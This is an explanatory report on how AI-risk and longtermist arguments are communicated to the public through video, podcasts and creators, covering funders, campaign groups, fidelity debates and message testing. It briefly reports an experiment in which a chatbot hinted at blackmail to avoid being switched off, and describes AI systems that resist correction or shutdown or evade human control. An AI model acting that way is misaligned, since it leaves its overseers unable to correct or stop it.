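# Communicating AI risk and longtermist ideas to the public through video and podcasts

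## Who is trying to tell the public about AI risk, and how they came to video

People who communicate AI risk to the public try to explain that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction, and often try to get their audiences to act. Most of them belong to, or take money from, a fairly small network of charities, researchers and donors. For years that network addressed specialists, officials and promising students. Since about 2025 it has put far more effort into YouTube, podcasts, TikTok and partnerships with popular video-makers.

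An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI safety is the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems, though journalists often use the name for the narrower community that worries about extinction. Much of that community developed alongside effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and acts on them. Many effective altruists also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists consider extinction especially bad because it would prevent all later generations from existing, but someone who expects an AI disaster within twenty years has ordinary reasons to worry without being a longtermist.

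New media here means video platforms, podcasts, newsletters and social media, where creators reach audiences without a newsroom or broadcaster. A creator is someone who makes videos, podcasts or posts for their own audience.

The basic argument for concern begins with AI companies' attempt to build superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. Developers train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and nobody can reliably ensure that a trained system has the goals its makers intended. A system with unintended goals and greater abilities than ours would have reason to resist correction or shutdown, and people might be unable to stop it.

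Experts disagree about how strong this argument is. According to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. They think the forecasts overrate existing technology and underrate how complicated the real world is. The reporters cited no survey to support "most". Someone can also reject the claim that the danger is imminent and still think that a modest chance of disaster within a few decades deserves a great deal of attention.

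### The communicators

Some organisations run channels of their own:

- 80,000 Hours gives careers advice and comes out of effective altruism. After more than a decade of newsletters, articles and long podcasts, its staff members Chana and Aric announced a YouTube channel, AI in Context, in July 2025.
- The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit with a YouTube channel and a podcast. It also pays outside creators, on terms set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator*.

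Others are campaign groups, for whom video serves a specific political demand:

- ControlAI is a British nonprofit. ControlAI advocates a global prohibition on developing superintelligent AI.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, spent most of its history on technical research. It now wants governments to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide.

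The independent creators are a mixed group:

- Robert Miles has explained AI safety research on YouTube for about ten years.
- Rational Animations makes animated films. Writer, its pseudonymous co-founder, started it to spread ideas from effective altruism and from the rationality community, an online movement devoted to better reasoning.
- Species is Drew Spartz's channel about AI danger, with more than 300,000 subscribers.
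- Doom Debates is an interview and debate show that Liron Shapira has hosted since 2024.

Among the funders, one stands out:

- Coefficient Giving carried the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported having helped its main donors, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, give away over $4 billion across many causes. It has funded AI safety since 2015.

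The people who make these videos are more independent than their funding. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) counted about $2.8 million in Open Philanthropy grants to Rational Animations, and the channel then told them that its grants from all sources totaled about $4.4 million. Most of the channels they examined relied on donations, though Species earned money from its content. Where donations pay for production, a few donors have a large say in which messages reach the public in polished form.

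### From officials to audiences

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that for about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The money produced trained people who found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. Reaching general audiences was a low priority, and some effective altruists thought it was hazardous. They worried about fidelity, meaning how much of an idea's content and qualifications survives when people pass it on. When Rational Animations was new, a commenter reminded Writer of a warning from Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours that broad outreach is hard to reverse because a wrong message lasts for years. Writer had already promised not to steer viewers towards the community's forums because he feared that many newcomers would spoil the discussion there.

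MIRI (2024) dated its turn towards the public to 2023, when its staff gave a TED talk, appeared on podcasts and argued in TIME for shutting down AI development. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the prevention of human extinction by AI to be "a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The signatories named in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers thought people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and wanted a short statement to overcome this.

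Communicators have relied ever since on the list of names attached to the sentence, which itself contained no argument, probability or policy. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, tells creators who apply for its funding that "top AI experts agree" on the point. The signatures prove that some top experts hold the view, but they are weaker evidence of what experts in general think.

In May 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy. MIRI's main audience was still policymakers and their staff, but it argued that it also had to reach the general public, because elected politicians want to please their constituents. It rejected advice to sound more diplomatic, and it asked people who had known about the risk for years, but had kept silent or talked only to other insiders, to start talking to friends and family. It was also considering a short book for general readers, which became *If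 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book came out in September 2025 and reached the New York Times bestseller list. According to 80,000 Hours, the two had decided that their research would achieve too little and come too late.

80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, because it found AGI by 2030 plausible. The first long film on AI in Context, a dramatisation of a forecast called AI 2027, appeared in July 2025. The team had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views, but the film had 8.9 million by the end of the year, according to the team's *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context's first two videos* (2025).

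All the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million. That is about 200 times as many, which is a strong argument for working with creators who already have an audience. FLI also started paying creators in 2025 and had funded 30 projects by April 2026.

In 2026 the same organisations and their allies began to train creators in groups. Jeffrey Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research told an audience in Berkeley that they did so because the field now had plenty of research on how AI can evade human control but lacked people to translate it. The Frame Fellowship brought 11 creators to San Francisco from January to March. In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, its co-founder estimated that in eight weeks they had made more than 260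 pieces and drawn over 7 million views. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* described a month-long bootcamp in July, for which nearly 60 people moved into a converted hotel in Berkeley. MIRI paid part of the cost, and anyone who failed to post a short video each day had to leave. Frame's second group, of 14 people, ran from September to November, and Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows* announced that several would work inside AI safety organisations.

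A warning from inside an AI company then drew a burst of attention. In 2022 Evan Hubinger, a young researcher at a little-known nonprofit, had said in a talk that an AI system which believed it could kill us would do so, but hardly anyone noticed. In September 2026, now leading a team at Anthropic, he responded to a colleague's resignation by writing that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Users of X saw the post tens of millions of times, according to Reporter.gr's *Πόσο ρεαλιστικές είναι οι προβλέψεις για αφανισμό της ανθρωπότητας σε 10 χρόνια*, a Greek version of a Washington Post story. His warning had barely changed in four years, but he now held a more prominent position, and AI agents had by then passed milestones in mathematics and broken into companies' servers. Nathan Lambert, formerly of the Allen Institute for AI, credited the safety community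 with foresight about the technology, but added that being right about recent trends does not make its more speculative forecasts come true.

The episode also raised the salience of AI, meaning how important people consider it compared with other issues. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quoted the pollster David Shor as finding that AI's salience rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year. Even so, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Crediting videos with a change in public opinion during 2026 requires separating their effect from that of such episodes and of the news in general.

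### Four aims that look alike

After the AI in Context team published its retrospective, a commenter who works in animal advocacy asked what the videos were for, arguing that awareness, public discussion and calls to politicians would each need a different film and a different test. The team largely agreed and said it had not yet worked out an end metric, so it did not know how much impact it was having. Other groups have clearer goals, but those goals differ.

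| Aim | Audience it needs | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Anyone willing to watch | Viewers can explain the argument, the evidence and the main objections, and hold a suitable degree of confidence |
| Recruiting specialists | A small number of people able to change career | People take up useful jobs in the field |
| Changing opinion | A large share of the public | Surveys find more concern, or higher salience |
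| Producing political pressure | Voters whom particular lawmakers will listen to | Messages, meetings, public commitments and eventually laws |

Informing viewers and changing their opinions are the easiest goals to confuse, because a worried viewer can look like an informed one. Hank Green, whose popular channel SciShow carried an episode sponsored by ControlAI, told the Washington Post that he wanted to expose his viewers to a variety of views on AI, and that he himself leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". A viewer who understood both sides and agreed with Green would be informed but not persuaded of the risk. In *Donate to Doom Debates*, Shapira is open about wanting to persuade. He promises high-quality discussion, but he will consider his mission a success when the average person realises that AI is life-threatening, and he wants to move people from abstract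 worry to urgent alarm. Public opinion is still some way from that. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships.

Recruitment can succeed with numbers that would be far too small for a broadcaster. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, in different ways, which AI safety creators they watched or liked. Every one of them named Robert Miles first, although other channels had more views, and three said they worked in the field because of his videos. Three careers might be worth more than a million casual viewers to 80,000 Hours, whose plan for 2025 included headhunting and a job board, though that few recruits would make no difference to a national opinion poll.

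Political pressure produces the results that are easiest to count. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, claimed more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers, from over 30,000 people, and the support of more than 110 UK lawmakers. View counts predict these results poorly. Michaël Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, compared two films that promoted ControlAI's tool for writing to representatives. A whole video on the request by Siliconversations, a small channel, led to over 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. A Rational Animations film with 1.4 million views led to far fewer, by Trazzi's account, though he gave no figure for it. He estimated the smaller video's rate at no less than 2.5 actions per hundred views. ControlAI's totals work out at about five messages per person, so probably well under 2.5% of its viewers acted,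 but the gap between the two films is still large.

An email to a lawmaker is evidence that a viewer was moved, but emails, views, subscriptions and worried survey answers are all poor evidence of what viewers understood. The central question about this work is therefore when methods that win attention and agreement leave audiences worse informed. This is a question about epistemic quality, meaning how well a communication helps its audience form accurate beliefs with the right degree of confidence.

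Spartz has described making a video about one of Anthropic's experiments, in which a chatbot hinted that it might use blackmail to stop people from switching it off. Almost nobody watched it. He then found a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper, changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and got 10 million views. The new word had a basis in the research, and the new title brought the experiment to far more people. But viewers who remember only that title will believe something more frightening about the experiment than the first title would have led them to believe, and the view count doesn't show how many viewers that is.

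## The case for careful, narrow communication and the case for mass reach

Spartz gave up some precision in his title and gained millions of viewers. Effective altruists were debating this kind of trade-off long before anyone trained TikTokers to talk about AI, and for several years the cautious side prevailed.

### The fidelity model

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that runs the movement's main conferences and online forum, adopted an explicit theory of how ideas get distorted as they spread. Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, began with the party game in which players whisper a message down a line and it comes out garbled. Written notes would preserve the message better, and a forwarded email almost perfectly, so how much of an idea survives depends partly on the channel.

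Vaughan worried more about effective altruism's ideas losing their context than about their wording being garbled. The main example was earning to give, the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their salary. The full argument covers whether somebody else would have done the same good anyway, what each person is unusually suited to, and which skills a career builds. A philosopher in the movement had written a 15-page paper on the argument, while newspapers ran headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

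Vaughan judged a channel by four features:

- Breadth is the number of ideas it has room for.
- Depth is the amount of detail and qualification each idea can have.
- Environment is whether the audience is in a setting where people change their minds.
- Feedback is whether the speaker can find out what the audience has misunderstood and adjust.

A heated political argument on Twitter fails on all four criteria, while a long conversation does well on them because a listener can object and the speaker can try again. CEA therefore put less effort into mass media and more into conferences, local meetings, books, podcasts and academic credibility.

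An organisation's own YouTube film does better on this test than a newspaper interview, because its makers choose its length and no journalist cuts it. But viewers still can't interrupt, and they will retell it to friends in a sentence or two.

Vaughan offered anecdotes, not measurements, and did not ask how much harm each misunderstanding does. Someone who thinks effective altruism just means giving to a few recommended charities is mistaken, but may still do some good. Half-understood ideas about AI could be more dangerous. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Karnofsky (2023) imagined someone trying to convince a friend that AI could soon be enormously powerful and that building it carelessly could be disastrous. The friend accepts the first claim, which is easier to grasp, but misses the second and sets out to help a favoured country or company build powerful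 AI first.

Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like this happen in several significant cases, but he gave no examples, so others can't check them. He was especially worried about national security officials, who are used to thinking about staying ahead of other countries. He still wanted people to talk about AI risk in public, but in a way that left listeners able to hold a reasonable position in a detailed back-and-forth. That is far more than most video makers expect of their viewers.

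### Awareness and inclination

Vaughan also drew on an older model from Cotton-Barratt's *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015), which places each person on two scales. Awareness is how much they know about a movement, and inclination is how favourably they regard it, or would if they knew more. Publicity, such as a stunt that gets into the news, mostly raises awareness. Advocacy, in Cotton-Barratt's sense, reaches fewer people and mostly improves their inclination.

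His worked example shows how publicity can backfire. A movement has 10,000 members, gains ten a day and will eventually level off at one million. A controversial stunt would bring in 300 people at once but permanently put off 1% of everyone who might ever have joined. At the movement's present size, 1% is only 100 people, so the stunt looks like a bargain. In the long run it is a bad deal:

- The 300 recruits bring the movement's growth forward by a month. A month of work from the roughly 990,000 people still to join comes to about 82,000 person-years.
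- The lost 1% eventually amounts to 10,000 people. Over twenty years at full size, that costs 200,000 person-years.

The conclusion depends heavily on those twenty years. Cotton-Barratt said awareness should come first when early work matters much more than later work, when nearly everyone will join once they know enough, when the movement's final size is fixed, or when inclination is very hard to change. He said inclination should come first when people take their attitudes from those around them, when the movement's final size depends on its reputation, or when the work needs political consensus.

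AI risk meets conditions on both lists. 80,000 Hours thinks AGI by 2030 is plausible, and someone who expects it by then has little reason to protect a pool of recruits for the 2040s. But the campaign groups want laws, which need consensus. The model therefore can't settle the argument about mass outreach, though it explains why people who agree about the danger disagree about publicity. It also assumes that a movement grows mainly through its own members, whereas in 2026 much of the public's interest in AI risk came from events that no outreach group controlled.

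In *Models of Community Building*, staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism wrote that people's inclination seems harder to change than their awareness, so they concentrated on informing people who were already well disposed. This is a sensible way to recruit specialists, but it is much less useful to a group that needs votes from people who have never heard of effective altruism.

### What silence costs

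The cautious policy had critics inside the movement, and they became louder after November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, became the most notorious effective altruist. In *Revisiting EA's media policy*, Arepo (2022) argued that discouraging supporters from talking to journalists leaves the coverage to the movement's detractors, because the movement can't discourage them from talking. Arepo had once mentioned effective altruism to a stranger at a board games event, who associated it only with an abuse allegation.

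Arepo also doubted that distorting an idea always makes it worse. The animal rights movement grew out of Peter Singer's philosophical case for animal welfare and changed it considerably, and campaigns to eat less meat promote a weaker version of the vegan ideal. Arepo thought both had been good for animals. In Arepo's view, CEA had never compared having a few people do exactly what it wanted with having many people do something close to it.

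The replies show that people knew little about how press interviews usually turn out. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, wrote that almost everyone he knew who had given interviews about the community regretted it. Sebastian Schwiecker, who runs a German organisation for effective giving, had spoken to 20 or 30 journalists in three years without a bad experience, though he mostly discussed global poverty, which is easier to explain. Another reader suggested, half-joking, that effective altruists flip a coin over each interview request and compare the resulting articles. Nobody in the discussion reported having run a test like this.

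The closest thing to data came from Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, who said surveys found that only about 5% of effective altruists had joined through the media, although most people who had heard of the movement had heard of it that way. Media coverage might therefore produce few recruits and most of the "haters", and a smaller media presence might keep 95% of the recruits and only a fifth of the hostility. Arepo answered that people rarely know what first made them receptive to an idea, so the 5% could be much too low. Neither could say how many of the hostile people would have been just as hostile if they had read a critic's account instead.

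That last comparison matters most for social media, where people will discuss a movement whether or not it takes part. A short post can't hold a long argument, but an official account can correct a false version of the argument and link to the full one. Fidelity is therefore a reason to be on social media, as long as the account is run well.

### Alfour's pipeline

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's programme of approaching lawmakers directly, thinks that caution has done far more damage than distortion. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, described a pipeline with four steps:

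1. Get people's attention. ControlAI uses advertisements for the public and cold emails for politicians.
2. Inform them about superintelligence, the risk of extinction and what could prevent it.
3. Persuade them to care.
4. Give them something to do.

ControlAI mostly skips the third step. Alfour calls persuasion "literally the easiest step" because people already want to stay alive. In his experience, most lawmakers have never heard the argument. Policy groups have acted as though lawmakers had heard and rejected it, and so have worried about whether they seem respectable.

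Alfour's "Spectre" is the habit of finding sophisticated reasons to do something other than tell the public and politicians about extinction risk. A researcher who fears extinction can work on safety at an AI company, a policy specialist can join a think tank that hardly mentions extinction, and a donor can fund either. Alfour grants that each choice is defensible by itself, but he argues that together they left the public and politicians uninformed for about ten years. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them supported its campaign, although experts had warned the group that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction.

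That is good evidence that the warning was wrong, at least in Britain, but weaker evidence that persuasion is easy. One reader of Alfour's essay counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the supporters, and pointed out that 33 had signed an unrelated motion about the harms of chatbots. The reader looked up five of the 35 and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. The statement the supporters signed notes that leading figures have called extinction risk a global priority and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation, but does not ask for the prohibition that ControlAI wants. Another reader replied that information may be enough to get a signature, but that lawmakers must be convinced before they will pass a law that costs powerful companies a lot of money.

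ControlAI's British campaign also conflicts less with the fidelity model than Alfour's tone suggests. ControlAI won those supporters in face-to-face briefings, where a lawmaker can ask questions and the speaker has time to answer. Vaughan would have rated that channel highly. The campaign is evidence for saying frightening things plainly, but it provides little evidence about doing so in a thirty-second message to a million strangers.

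### Fernandez's frontier

Ronny Fernandez shares the cautious side's instincts but argues for the thirty-second version. In *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk* (2026), he explains his decision to help run Plz Don't Kill Us, the short-video bootcamp. He holds that people should reason by rules they would also want their opponents to follow, including opponents who turn out to be terribly wrong. He describes people who raise the alarm about AI as promoters of a moral panic, a term he uses whether or not the alarm is justified. Because such promoters have a bad record, he thinks they owe the public unusually reasonable arguments.

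Fernandez expected the bootcamp's videos to fall below the standards of the older AI safety groups. In April 2026, days before applications opened, someone committed at least one act of political violence against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his family. The attacker seemed to share some of the ideas that Fernandez wanted to spread. Fernandez spent eight hours reconsidering, then decided to run the programme once and see how it went.

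His basic reason is that companies are recklessly racing to build something that could kill everyone and, all else equal, it is better for more people to know. Treating the matter as an explicit trade-off finally convinced him. If every possible video were plotted on a chart, with epistemic quality on the vertical axis and reach on the horizontal, some could be improved in both respects at once. The rest lie along a frontier, where more of one means less of the other. He says nobody sensible wants a flawless argument that reaches almost no one, or rubbish that reaches everyone. Reasonable people can disagree about the best point between those extremes, but they have to argue for a particular point, not just for being "more careful".

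He places Robert Miles and AI in Context somewhere in the middle of the spectrum. He thinks their viewers are mostly technical men in their late twenties and early thirties, so he wants to add videos further to the right on that spectrum. He admits that choosing people for their ability to go viral favours those who stir up anger and defend a side. He replies that the bootcamp can also select for honest curiosity, though it shouldn't select for that alone.

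Fernandez accepts using an attractive presenter to get people to watch, but dislikes using one to make a bad argument more convincing. He rules out deliberately misleading an audience or inciting violence. He would correct a creator who made an honest mistake, and would eventually disown one who kept making careless mistakes. He finds it harder to decide about creators who mislead people about something complicated and can't be talked out of it. He expects most of the risk to come from them, but would still lean towards including them.

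The chart is a useful answer to anyone who treats every loss of nuance as a reason to stop, but it has some gaps. In this report, reach means how many people see something and for how long, whereas Fernandez measures it by how much a video adds to the political will to restrain AI companies. A misleading video that frightened many voters would score well, so his horizontal axis already includes some of the persuasion he distrusts. The trade-off also justifies only videos that are on the frontier. Making a video cruder doesn't guarantee an audience. Transformer reported that most participants in the July bootcamp did not go viral.

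The most serious gap is that the chart treats each video separately. A viewer's reaction to one video may depend on the others they have seen, and Fernandez raises an objection based on this possibility.

### Judging a view by its average argument

Sceptical people can't look for the best case for every cause they are asked to support. Fernandez suggests that they judge a view by the average quality of the arguments they come across, and he thinks this is rational. If he is right, many weak videos could make people less likely to believe a strong one.

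He finds the objection sound but "galaxy-brained", internet slang for overly clever reasoning. His rule is that an elaborate argument against a simple plan must be exceptionally strong to prevail. The rule is a good defence against the excuses Alfour complains about. It works less well here, because the idea that people judge a cause by the samples they see isn't very elaborate. Fernandez's simple argument also applies only "all else equal", and the objection is that this condition isn't met.

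Suppose a careful film reaches 100,000 people with an argument of strength 10. Viewers average the strength of all the arguments they have met. An average of 2 or below convinces nobody, and each point above 2 convinces another 5% of viewers. If viewers have met no other arguments, their average is 10, and the film convinces 40% of them, or 40,000 people.

Now creators release six short clips, each with a strength of 3. The film's whole audience and 300,000 new people see them. The average strength for the film's audience falls to (10 + 6 × 3) / 7 = 4, which convinces 10% of them, or 10,000. The average for the new people is 3, which convinces 5% of them, or 15,000. Four times as many people have heard of the issue, but the number convinced has fallen from 40,000 to 25,000.

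Small changes to the invented assumptions reverse the result:

| Assumption | People who have heard | People convinced | Share convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film only | 100,000 | 40,000 | 40% |
| Film and clips, as above | 400,000 | 25,000 | 6% |
| Only half the film's audience sees the clips | 400,000 | 40,000 | 10% |
| The clips reach 600,000 newcomers | 700,000 | 40,000 | 6% |
| The clips have a strength of 4 | 400,000 | about 44,000 | 11% |
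| The film's audience judges by the best argument | 400,000 | 55,000 | 14% |

The share of people convinced falls in every version with clips, including the last, where the clips put nobody off. A lower share therefore doesn't prove harm, because the new audience may simply be harder to convince. The better test is whether the clips convince more newcomers than they lose among people who would otherwise have heard only the strong case. That depends on how weak the clips are, how many newcomers they reach, how much the audiences overlap, and whether people really average the arguments they hear. Fernandez's plan to reach people who don't watch Miles or AI in Context looks better by this test than he claims, because if the audiences are separate, the clips dilute the strong case for few people.

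The example leaves out what happens to the 285,000 newcomers who were not convinced. If they forget the clips, a better film can still persuade them later. But if they decide that AI risk is silly, the clips have wasted the first chance to persuade them, which is the kind of loss Cotton-Barratt warned about.

Experiments give the averaging assumption only partial support. In *The paradox of argument strength* (2024), Obermaier and Koch tested German readers' reactions to arguments for local projects and a health check. Adding three weak arguments to a strong one for renovating a cultural centre raised support from 3.88 to 4.22 on a five-point scale. In a similar experiment about a railway line, adding weak arguments lowered support from 3.75 to 3.47. That was still well above the plain average of the four arguments, about 3.0, since the weak arguments alone scored 2.70. Readers had seen a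 wider gap in strength between the railway arguments, and Obermaier and Koch concluded from all four of their studies that moderately good arguments add to a strong one while very weak ones reduce its effect. *When Less is More*, a preprint that included arguments about AI regulation, found signs of dilution in its first study but did not replicate them in its second.

A weak argument may be more likely to backfire when listeners expect the speaker to present their strongest evidence. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, had 723 people judge whether five hidden sticks were longer than five inches on average. A contestant could see all the sticks and revealed one of them, knowing they would win if the judge said "longer". About two thirds of the participants expected the contestant to reveal the longest stick. When they saw one only slightly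 over five inches, they inferred that the rest must be shorter, and their average belief fell to about 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other third didn't expect the longest stick, and their average stayed at 50.

Viewers expect a campaign group's advertisement to make the best case available, so a weak argument there may do more harm than the same argument in a passing remark by a make-up influencer. The influencer would probably lose much of this advantage if her followers learned that an AI safety group had trained her.

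## Explaining concern for the distant future to a general audience

The obvious argument to lead with when asking the public to care about human extinction is that they themselves might die. Longtermists also care about the loss of every later generation, but they have found this much harder to explain.

### Why the argument is hard to convey

The case for longtermism is that future people matter, there could be a great many of them, and we can affect how their lives go. General audiences have trouble with each of these claims.

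Estimates of how many people could live in the future are too large to picture. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of at least 10<sup>16</sup>, or ten million billion. In Salon's *Selling “longtermism”* (2022), Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, reported a far larger figure from the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They had written that the Milky Way could hold 10<sup>45</sup> digital people, conscious beings living inside computer simulations. Using the larger figure makes the argument sound stranger as well as bigger.

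Longtermists also multiply these numbers by small probabilities. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the project saves 8,000 lives on average. If Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives count too, it saves ten billion. Many longtermists accept this kind of calculation, but a sceptic can reply that anybody could use it to justify any request by claiming a large enough benefit.

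The moral premises may also be an obstacle. *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* describes distant generations as in a sense the ultimate outgroup, because they are strangers who can't repay us or retaliate. Even sympathetic people doubt that preventing a birth is like causing a death. Karnofsky wrote in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented* that he had "very mixed feelings" about treating the two as equal, but he thinks the danger from AI is big enough to work on without counting future lives.

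Communicators may not need to convince audiences that far-future people matter as much as people alive today. Riedener argues in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* that caring equally about both would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful, but still thinks we should plausibly do much more for the far future than we do. Floris (2026) argues that respecting distant people's rights should be a key priority even if they are not our moral equals.

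### Kurzgesagt and *What We Owe the Future*

Kurzgesagt, a German animation channel with grants from Open Philanthropy, used simple arithmetic to show how many people could live in the future. In *The Last Human* (2022), the channel begins with the common fear that humanity is near its end, then asks when the last human will be born and how many people there will ever be. About 117 billion people have lived so far. At 125 million births a year, slightly fewer than now, another 800,000 years would add 100 trillion people, or about 850 for each person who has ever lived. Settling other star systems would make the total far larger.

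Pictures let viewers compare these quantities without counting zeros, but they don't address doubts about whether we owe the extra people anything or know how to help them. The August 2022 film *Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse?* gives viewers a reason to treat extinction differently from a catastrophe with survivors. It uses disasters such as the fall of Rome to argue that civilisation could recover even after losing most of its people.

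MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, published *What We Owe the Future* the same month. Articles by or about him appeared in the New York Times, the New Yorker, the Guardian, the BBC and TIME. He preferred simple thought experiments to enormous numbers. In one, a hiker breaks a glass bottle on a path and a child later cuts herself on it. MacAskill asks whether it matters if the child is hurt next week or in a hundred years. In another, the reader imagines living every human life in turn, including future ones, and considers how the present generation should behave.

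The broken glass example shows well why we shouldn't ignore harm just because it is far in the future. But the child in the story will exist whatever the hiker does. A reader can accept the example and still think that extinction wouldn't wrong people who never get to exist, so the example doesn't address the hardest premise.

MacAskill also made the claim more modest. Strong longtermism holds that protecting future generations should be *the* key moral priority of our time, while the book argues that it should be *a* key priority. He also presented himself as a convert. In publicity pieces collected in Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023), he recalled that the idea of helping unknown future people had "initially left me cold", unlike his earlier work on malaria nets and deworming.

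He judged the early coverage mostly positive. He said critics objected more to Elon Musk's endorsement, the movement's billionaires and utilitarianism than to longtermism. But he was not a neutral judge, and positive reviews are poor evidence of what readers understood. Three months after publication, FTX collapsed, and its founder had funded many longtermist projects.

### Leaving the future out

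A few months before the book appeared, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, had advised against this whole approach. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052. On those dates, AI could kill a reader under 50 and everyone they know. Alexander saw no point in first persuading that reader to value people in the year 30,000. Doing so invites the complaint that longtermists neglect people who are suffering now, and it starts an argument about predicting the far future when the important question is how likely a disaster is. Matthew Yglesias made a similar case in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*

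Alexander admitted that longtermism and concern for only the present can lead to different choices. One example is a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and having a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the present. A longtermist would choose to prevent the war without hesitation. Alexander thought such choices almost never arise in practice.

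In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Eli Lifland (2022) doubted that reducing existential risk would still be the top priority for someone who gave future people no weight. To test this, he compared the cost of saving the lives of people alive today. He assumed that spending $3 billion over 30 years would cut the risk of AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%. With eight billion people alive, that would save an expected eight million lives, at $375 each. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that saving a life through global health work cost about $4,500.

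AI safety looks about twelve times better than global health, but Lifland thought estimates this rough could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. One commenter expected that, after the first billion dollars, further donations to reduce existential risk would achieve 10 to 100 times less. Saving a life would then cost between $3,750, which is about the same as in global health, and $37,500, which is eight times worse. If future generations are worth a hundred times as much as the present one, even the higher figure falls below $400. Another commenter noted that people now alive will gradually die anyway, so a catastrophe late in the century would kill fewer of them than Lifland assumed.

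The hidden premise therefore matters little to whether people should worry about extinction, but a lot to how much they should give up to prevent it. MacAskill raised a related problem in his reply to Alexander. Someone who cares only about the present generation may hear that AI could bring enormous benefits, decide the risk is comparatively small, and want to build AI faster.

Suppose AI built today had a 5% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise cure ageing, and that waiting fifty years would cut the risk to 1%. Many adults would die during the wait, so someone who considers only people now alive might reasonably refuse it, while someone who also considers later generations would find it clearly worthwhile. Groups that want to halt AI development, such as MIRI, are asking for this kind of sacrifice.

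Alexander replied to Lifland that ordinary people choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages don't compare cost-effectiveness. He added that his own longtermism came down to a feeling that extinction would be "extra bad" compared with billions of deaths. Lifland answered that a pitch is more honest if it includes that feeling. He cared most about honesty towards people who might spend their careers on the problem, and was less sure how much it mattered with donors and policymakers. Even a short video can follow his suggestion to open with the near-term danger and then say plainly that humanity's long future is part of the reason for giving it such priority.

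MacAskill doubted that leading with existential risk was better publicity. He cited message tests by Rethink Priorities, a research group linked to effective altruism, in which "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did better than "existential risk". The three most popular messages were about preparing for pandemics and other threats, the chance that one's children or grandchildren will face a disaster, and a good future for the grandchildren's generation and the one after it. Two of these are mainly about danger, as a commenter on Alexander's post observed, and none is about the very distant future.

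A psychology professor in the same discussion guessed that hopeful visions would reach some people that warnings don't, including religious believers, but that a future full of machines would put many of them off. He called this a hunch that someone should test.

### How the public judges extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. He thought it was between the two wars, because the 1% who survive the first could rebuild and have descendants.

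Schubert and colleagues tested this by asking about catastrophes that kill 80% or 100% of humanity. They counted participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they thought going from 80% to 100% was worse than going from no deaths to 80%. They asked different groups different versions of the question, first among 1,251 people in Britain and then among 855 in the United States.

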